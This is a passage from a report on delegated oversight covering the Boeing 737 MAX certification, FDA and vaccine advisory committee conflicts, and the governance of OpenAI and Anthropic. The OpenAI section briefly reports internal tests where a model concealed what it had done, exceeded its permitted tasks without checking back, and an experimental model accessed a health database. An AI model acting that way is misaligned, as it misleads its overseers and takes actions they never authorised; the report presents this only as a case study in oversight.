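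Hours after the managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In August the FAA provisionally accepted that pilots could train on a computer instead of a simulator, which it thought would take about two hours.

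Some delegated employees noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another raised concerns about bad sensor data and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed those concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Some of its flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, as Courthouse News reported. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes, including the increase in MCAS's power. Boeing spread its description of the system over several documents and gave the FAA only a summary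 of its hazard analysis, which arrived too late to influence the design. A better-organised FAA could have pieced more of this together, but only if somebody there had already suspected that MCAS was important.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which commonly allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot expects a fault and knows which one it will be. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the guidance, but it did find a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even with events they expected.

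MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees.

Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without trouble. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as "catastrophic". In ten seconds the stabiliser could move more than twice as far as in four. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegated employees knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone informed the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

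The assumption about pilots affected how serious an MCAS failure looked on paper. Boeing's safety assessment classed one as hazardous, which is a step below catastrophic, and the probability of a hazardous failure had to be no more than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions:

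1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The system itself could therefore have a failure rate as high as one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The review team thought Boeing had misapplied the second number, which came from guidance on choosing test flights. Even with a better number, the calculation would have depended on the "hazardous" rating, but Boeing had written in its own hazard assessments that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

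This is a case of inductive risk, because an optimistic assumption about how quickly pilots will react exposes passengers to more danger. Boeing's engineers made this seemingly technical assumption on the passengers' behalf, and the FAA's guidance made it easy for them to do so.

### Pressure on delegated employees

In 2016, while certification was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages may be too high for delegated employees as a whole. But the FAA's Boeing office also interviewed delegated employees and made a formal finding about undue pressure, which suggests the problem was real.

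Some of the pressure on judgement came from within the FAA. In a draft February 2020 survey of staff in its aviation safety organisation, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. About a third cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including one over lightning protection on the 787. These managers did not work for Boeing, so a rule about who pays the decision-makers would not have prevented this pressure.

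### The decision to keep the aircraft flying

On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times on the same aircraft, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

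The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a runaway stabiliser, but deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft order. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

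A lifetime estimate does not directly give the risk of a few months' flying. As an illustration, if the crashes were spread evenly over 30 years of flying, there would be one every two years, so six months would bring an expected 0.25 crashes and about 48 deaths. That winter's risk would have been lower, because most of the fleet had yet to be built. An official could have accepted the estimate and still preferred a quick repair to grounding the aircraft. But that is a judgement about how many lives to risk to avoid disruption, and the passengers who bore the risk had no part in it.

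Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for this decision than for the original certification. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not reassessed possible failures after the 2016 redesign, nor tested how a combination of failures would affect pilots in a simulator. The FAA then had an alarming estimate, evidence that the safety analysis was incomplete, and the power to ground the fleet, but it repeatedly said it lacked the data to do so. A year later its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told House staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

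On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its sensor had also failed, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

### Could the FAA have done without delegation?

Defenders of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. In the five years before the review team reported, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide ended in a fatal crash, and one passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than ten years. The team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough FAA involvement. Two senior Republicans on the House committee argued that the FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves,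 Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The inspector general later agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, though he also found serious weaknesses in it.

The safety record is real, but it is weak evidence about the effect of delegation. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and nobody knows what the record would have been if the FAA had done all the work itself. The review team also warned that as aircraft systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

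The argument about staff is stronger. The FAA would have struggled to hire enough people to replace Boeing's 1,500 delegated employees, and many of the best candidates would have come from Boeing. Excluding the delegated employees would also have been a mistake, since they asked some of the best questions about MCAS.

But the FAA could have caught this fault without doing everything itself. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The agency needed to choose the few items its own engineers should examine, and it depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the aircraft were new and how they could fail. Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an older system, which influenced what the FAA chose to inspect. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if developers decided which capabilities to report. Companies that choose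 their own auditors have even more influence over what outsiders examine.

A regulator can therefore delegate much of the checking, but it needs its own way of finding out what to check. Direct and protected contact with the manufacturer's engineers would have helped the FAA more than additional documents.

### The FAA and the six questions

The FAA had a clear mandate from Congress to certify aircraft and to delegate that work, but its expertise was uneven. It had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, which is where the MCAS assessment went wrong, and some engineers in its office overseeing Boeing knew little about key parts of the MAX.

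The FAA could have demanded far more evidence than it saw, but it relied on what Boeing submitted. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The people who did understand those assessments depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

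The people at risk were also poorly represented. A contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Boeing protected Southwest's interest in cheap training, while passengers' interest in well-trained pilots had no comparable protection. The FAA answers to the US government, but both crashes happened abroad, and only eight of the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens. Foreign authorities could protect their passengers by closing their airspace to the MAX, but they had less influence over its design.

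The FAA's decisions were binding, which made its mistakes more dangerous, because airlines and passengers took its certificate as proof that the aircraft was safe.

### Delegation after the crashes

The FAA's later review of the MAX (2021) listed as its first two safety issues that MCAS used a single sensor and that it issued repeated commands. The House investigation led to bipartisan legislation, as the committee's chairs recalled in *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

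That law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and explain how it can fail. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts for the agency, and supervisors who interfere with these employees can face civil penalties. The FAA must also validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. The rules on disclosure and human behaviour address the two main gaps in the FAA's knowledge of MCAS, though the disclosure rule still relies on manufacturers to be candid.

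The FAA has also used Technical Advisory Boards, which look for new design features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether the agency's specialists have reviewed the major issues. The agency formed one to recertify the MAX and another for the Boeing 777X, according to Union College. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as still open. One of those two would update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a new version of an old aircraft mainly by examining what has changed.

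Boeing kept its delegated authority, and in 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years from 1 June. In 2019 the agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In late September 2025 it gave back part of that power, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Inspecting finished aircraft more carefully would not have removed MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

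## US medical advisory committees: keeping experts while controlling their conflicts

Much of what the FAA knew about the 737 MAX came from people Boeing paid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, employs its own scientists and also asks outside experts for advice. Many of these experts are academics, but drug companies also pay leading specialists for advice. The FDA would lose some of the most knowledgeable people if it excluded everyone who had taken such money, but if it excluded nobody, its advice might come from people with a reason to favour a product.

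### Who sits on an FDA committee

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. They meet in public to discuss a product or a scientific question, and often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug. Most members are specialists who serve for up to four years. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, each of the two committees that review opioids has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. The FDA can add temporary members who know the topic of a particular meeting. It invited an average of 29 members to each of the 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025.

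The law requires a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for patients and their caregivers. A committee may also include an industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence.

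### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before a meeting, each member lists on a confidential form any investments, grants, contracts and other interests linked to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA ethics staff then look for conflicts. Federal law generally requires members to stay out of, or recuse themselves from, meetings that could affect their own financial interests.

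The alternative is a waiver, which lets a member take part despite the conflict. The FDA can grant one if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. It must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for granting the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, it granted a waiver to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA said it needed the member's expertise and the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

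The FDA sent 496 invitations for the 17 opioid meetings, and there were 15 recusals and one waiver. It also authorised seven members to take part even though a reasonable person might have questioned their impartiality, for instance because of a close relationship with someone involved. The FDA does not publish those authorisations. Some fields need waivers far more often than others. The cancer drugs committee received 24 between June 2018 and September 2024, while nine other drug committees received none.

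Outsiders can read each waiver but cannot easily check whether the FDA treats similar cases alike. In 2019 the agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure for judging financial conflicts in order to update it. It had not issued a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a timetable for issuing the guidance.

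The rules also fit patient and consumer representatives badly. A patient's stake in a decision about her disease is not a conflict of interest, but she may also help run a charity that takes money from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group with pharmaceutical funding, and at 11% the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. The disclosure form covers such ties only in a short section headed "Other Involvements". The study did not test whether the ties affected votes.

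Members of the public who speak at meetings do not have to disclose anything. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, covers several studies of these speakers. It reports that the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high among speakers with financial conflicts as among those without.

### Two studies of ties and votes

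In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of the cases they examined ended in recusal. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

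The researchers selected one yes-or-no vote from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. Committees with a higher share of conflicted members were no more likely to favour a drug, and removing the conflicted members' votes would not have reversed any result. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because many committees voted unanimously for the drug, and removing any member's vote from a unanimous committee, conflicted or not, shrinks the margin.

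They then compared individuals within the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes. The sponsor is the company whose drug the committee is reviewing.

| Member's financial tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 11 | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) |
| Competitor | 18 | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| Either | 23 | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) |

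A ratio of 1.10 means that if half of the other members voted yes, about 55% of those with a tie would. But self-interest alone would lead someone with a stake in a competitor to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. They also warn that 11 meetings were too few to say much about ties to the sponsor.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It compared members who had no financial ties with members who had ties only to the sponsor, and with members who had ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

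Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it (p = 0.03). Members with ties to both sides had 1.16 times the odds, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect (p = 0.48). The effect was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, at 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005).

Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences in probability behind them. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, or odds of about 1.08 (0.52/0.48). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.97 gives odds of about 5.4, or a probability of 84%. *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The Incidental Economist, 2014) gives the same figure, and puts the probability for members with any kind of sponsor-only tie at 63%.

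The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. A rise from 52% to 63% is a ratio of about 1.2, well inside the wide range that Lurie and colleagues found for ties to the sponsor. One biased vote also seldom decides the outcome. Suppose that ten members without ties each have a 52% chance of voting yes, independently of one another, and that an eleventh has a tie only to the sponsor. Her vote matters only when the others split five to five, which happens about 24% of the time. Since the tie raises her own chance of voting yes by 11 percentage points, it changes the result in

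0.24 × 0.11 = about 2.6% of votes.

For a member of the sponsor's advisory board, the same calculation gives about 8%. Both figures are probably too high, because real members hear the same evidence and tend to agree.

Several biased members can matter much more than one. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, people who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting, but it took place after the period they studied.

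Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite specialists onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. In that case, stopping the payments would not change their opinions, but the FDA would still have good reason to bar them from voting on it.

### Would a ban on ties work?

A blanket ban would exclude people with ties to several competing firms, although Pham-Kanter could not detect any difference between their votes and those of members without ties. Her estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. A rule against voting on a drug while sitting on its maker's advisory board would exclude fewer experts and still address the largest effect she found.

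Congress came close to banning members with conflicts in 2007, when it capped the number of waivers, but it removed the cap in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicts were linked to votes against approval. The paper also found that the law effectively excluding conflicted members led to a sharp drop in the average member's expertise and an unintended increase in votes for approval. Other things may have changed after the law, including the drugs that committees reviewed, so the increase in votes for approval is harder to interpret than the loss of expertise.

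There is still a case for stricter rules. Lurie and colleagues argue that no court would tolerate this much bias in a jury. They also note that 7 of the 16 committees had conflict rates of 20% or less, which suggests that the FDA could find enough experts if it tried harder. A patient might reasonably object to a voting committee member who owns shares in the drug's maker, whatever the average effect of such ties.

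A strict rule would exclude more experts in some fields than in others. In the 2006 study, conflict rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive drugs committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, so a rule that the first could easily follow might exclude half of the second's usual members. A public body choosing advisers on AI could also distinguish between someone with shares in one developer and someone who has consulted for several, but it cannot use votes on drugs to estimate how large either bias would be.

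### Aducanumab: advice against, then approval

The FDA makes the final decision and can go against a committee's recommendation. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions and found that they matched 88% of the time. After a vote in favour of a new drug, the FDA approved it in 142 of 147 cases. After a vote against, it still approved 20 of 60, sometimes years later, when new evidence may have appeared. The high rate of agreement does not prove that committees persuade the FDA, because members may just be predicting its decision.

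The best-known disagreement is over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2020, a committee considered whether clinical trials showed that the drug worked, and voted almost unanimously against it. The FDA approved it in 2021. The agency acknowledged that the trials left doubt about the benefit to patients, but it used accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on an indirect measure when a disease is serious. It reasoned that the drug reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It required the manufacturer to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

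The FDA had the right to disagree, and deciding how much uncertainty to accept for patients with few other treatments is partly a value judgement. But whether less plaque means slower decline is a scientific question. The committee was well placed to answer it, and the FDA had not asked it to vote on that. Peter argues that authority loses legitimacy when it ignores available expertise, which counts against the FDA. The agency could have called the committee back before approving the drug on a new basis.

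The FDA also decides whether to ask for advice. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA seldom reconvened a committee before approving a drug the committee had voted against.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 of its members and appointed new ones.

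Kennedy had told senators that the committee was "plagued" with conflicts and that 97% of its members had them. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that he wrote that a "clean sweep" was necessary to restore public confidence in vaccine science. He also complained that some members were last-minute appointees of the Biden administration, according to AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows*. The argument about confidence does not depend entirely on the 97% figure, because a committee the public distrusts may fail to persuade people even when its advice is good.

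But the figure, from a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine, was badly out of date. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, calculated the share of voting members who reported a conflict at each of 99 ACIP meetings between 2000 and 2024. The annual average fell from 43% to 5%. From 2016 to 2024 it was 6.2%, or less than one member per meeting, and most of the ties were research funding. Consulting fees accounted for 0.1% and stock, royalties or ownership for 0.6%.

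These figures rely on members' own reports, so they would miss any payment a member hid. They may also overstate the problem, because ACIP members sometimes listed past relationships that the CDC did not count as conflicts. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, only one of the 17 people Kennedy dismissed had reported potential conflicts. She had run vaccine trials and recused herself from discussions and decisions about those vaccines.

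The old committee supported the use of vaccines in nearly all cases. A critic could argue that its real problem was a shared enthusiasm for vaccines, which no financial form would reveal. American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees* instead attributes the committee's record to its considering only vaccines that the FDA has already licensed. The forum accepts that agency leaders may dismiss members but says that ethics committees have historically judged conflicts of interest.

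Democrats on the Senate health committee said the replacement members were making recommendations based on pseudoscience, according to Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. In January 2026 Kennedy's department cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, bypassing even the new committee.

Medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments, all the votes the new committee had taken and the January changes, according to *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) by the American Academy of Pediatrics, one of the plaintiffs. Murphy held that the appointments had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a fairly balanced membership. He found meaningful vaccine expertise in only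 about 6 of 15 members, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026) in Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter critical of Kennedy.

Supporters of Kennedy reply that the same Act gives committees "solely" advisory functions and leaves policy to the president or other federal officials. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense makes this argument in The Defender's *Children's Health Defense Will Appeal Rulings in High-Profile Vaccine Lawsuit* (2026). Kennedy once chaired the group, which is critical of vaccines, publishes The Defender and has tried to join the case.

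The government appealed in April. At a hearing in October 2026, one appeals judge said he could not tell what authority Murphy's order rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The court did not rule that day. The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* reports that ACIP has not met since December 2025. The order has therefore left the CDC without a working vaccine committee, even though the one it blocked was poorly qualified.

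### The six questions for both kinds of committee

| Question | FDA drug committees | Vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The FDA appoints members under federal law | The health secretary appoints members under federal law |
| What did it know? | Specialists, with temporary members for each topic | Its charter requires knowledge of vaccines, which the judge found in about 6 of 15 new members |
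| What could it inspect? | Mainly what the company and FDA staff present | Data presented at meetings, though critics say the new committee did not let CDC scientists present theirs |
| Who could pay or dismiss its members? | Companies can pay them, within the conflict rules, and the health secretary or FDA commissioner can dismiss them | Companies could pay them, within the conflict rules, and the health secretary dismissed all of them |
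| Whom did it represent? | Usually one consumer and one patient representative, some with ties to industry-funded groups | Mainly medical expertise, with medical associations in liaison roles |
| Was its decision binding? | No | Formally no, but laws on insurance and free vaccines for children refer to its recommendations |

### Can conflict rules remove competence?

Kennedy could have dismissed the committee's members without citing conflicts of interest. He was a lawfully appointed official, and expertise does not give anyone a right to keep a seat. If he had said only that he wanted different advice, the public could have judged the dismissals as a change of policy. By citing conflicts, he presented them as a way to get more trustworthy evidence, which they did not achieve. The ordinary rules had already kept the one member with reported conflicts out of the relevant decisions, and dismissing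 the other 16 removed their expertise without removing any reported conflict.

Officials can therefore use conflict rules to remove competent advisers, even when they sincerely believe in the rules. The danger is greater where expertise is scarce, because nearly every qualified person has some tie that an opponent can point to. An official who disliked an AI panel's advice could disqualify much of the panel for its members' past work with developers.

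Published thresholds would make this harder, particularly if ethics staff applied them to each member individually and the official who receives the advice had to give reasons for overruling the staff. The FDA already has much of this system, but it still needs to republish the guidance it withdrew in 2019.

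## OpenAI's board, Anthropic's trust and Meta's Oversight Board: overseers set up by the company

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could replace a whole vaccine committee because the official it advises also appoints its members. A company that creates its own overseer has even more freedom, because it writes the rules on who sits on the body, what its members can see, and how the company can later change or abolish it. Such a body may still be worth having, since it can be closer to the evidence than most regulators and can act long before a legislature does.

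One way to judge these bodies is by whether they can stop the company from doing something dangerous. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling an AI system takes more than the power to warn, audit or recommend. It requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent harm in time, and who are held accountable if they fail. They ask every AI laboratory to name the person responsible for each major decision, give the date the arrangement took effect and publish a number that outsiders can measure. They also ask for evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, which they otherwise consider "a claim, not a fact".

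### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used that power in September 2026, confirming on the 28th that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had planned an October launch, but internal tests found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform, without checking back for instructions.

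Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, but Rai does not say who made it or mention the company's Safety and Security Committee. The safety staff may have overruled the product managers, the directors may have stepped in, or everyone may have agreed from the start. Each possibility would lead to a different prediction about what OpenAI will do when a flawed model is worth more money. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI has shown that it can stop a release but has not shown who has the authority to do so.

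Jain said that safety involves "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Setting a bar for stopping implies a view about how bad the harm would be compared with the delay. OpenAI both set the bar and judged whether its model had met it. The people who would have borne the harm, or missed the benefits, had no part in either decision.

The decision to shelve the model counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a launch it had planned for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, shortly before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product, and the company was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed an Australian health database. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps,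 who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Shelving one model is little evidence of how OpenAI would act then.

### What a public benefit corporation may do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies that commit to balancing their shareholders' interests with the public good. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

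The law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account.

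So the legal form protects directors who make an expensive decision for the sake of safety, but it does not push them to make one. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. The experts Ortutay interviewed say the company also has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Kreps worries that people in Silicon Valley who sincerely believe their work helps humanity may not ask the right questions about how to measure that.

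### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide the missing accountability. The trust has seats for five trustees, who vote as a unit. It owns one Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's seven directors.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a dangerous release against the managers' wishes, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors who would overrule the managers. The release could happen before they managed either. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. The company must warn the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate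 structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that sets out the company's certificate of incorporation.

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has also been insecure. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. One of those directors resigned in May 2026, and according to loops, the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the shareholders' three and normally has the casting vote in a tie, so during those months the shareholders' directors could have outvoted the trust's.

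The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. The power to appoint directors is of little use if trustees are slow to exercise it, and such delays are hard for outsiders to notice.

### The founders' votes after the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the offering, the company arranged to give its seven co-founders a special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so four co-founders can decide those elections.

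The founders also have votes from their ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts these at 1.6% of total voting power for each founder after the offering. If all seven voted together, they would have

50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3% of the votes.

The trust and the founders may share control of the deciding seat on the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated rewrite of a news agency story, the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates a seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee.

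An automated rewrite is a weak source for a detail this important, but other evidence is consistent with it. In its filing, Anthropic wrote only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules usually require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because a single holder, the trust, controls most of its board. If HeadTopics is right, that exemption allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

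### How the founders could dissolve the trust

Anthropic has always kept a way to overrule the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original terms, which allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Anthropic described the amendment process as a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and the trust as a modest experiment.

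NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors therefore cannot remove it by themselves, however much money a safety decision costs them, but the founders can if enough other shareholders vote with them.

How many they need depends on which votes count. If the special founders' share counts, the founders have a majority already and the second condition adds nothing. If only ordinary shares count, each founder has about 3.2% of them, so the seven have

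7 × 3.2 = 22.4%,

and would need roughly another 28% from employees or investors. Legal experts and commentators seem to assume something closer to the second case. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

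Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most shareholders do, and some joined the company because of that concern. But NPR estimates that together they hold $232 billion of its equity. If the trustees wanted a delay that would cut the share price and a dispute followed, employees would be voting on whether to keep those trustees.

The need for unanimity gives the trust some protection, since one founder who disagrees can save it. That protection is weaker because the seven are close. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. However, they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and they may well be more willing than ordinary investors to lose money for safety. The arrangement makes sense if the main threat to Anthropic's mission comes from the stock market, but it offers much less protection if the founders misjudge a risk, which is when an independent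 body would be most useful.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. The Standard reports that the founders' special share will eventually disappear and that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

### What the trustees know and own

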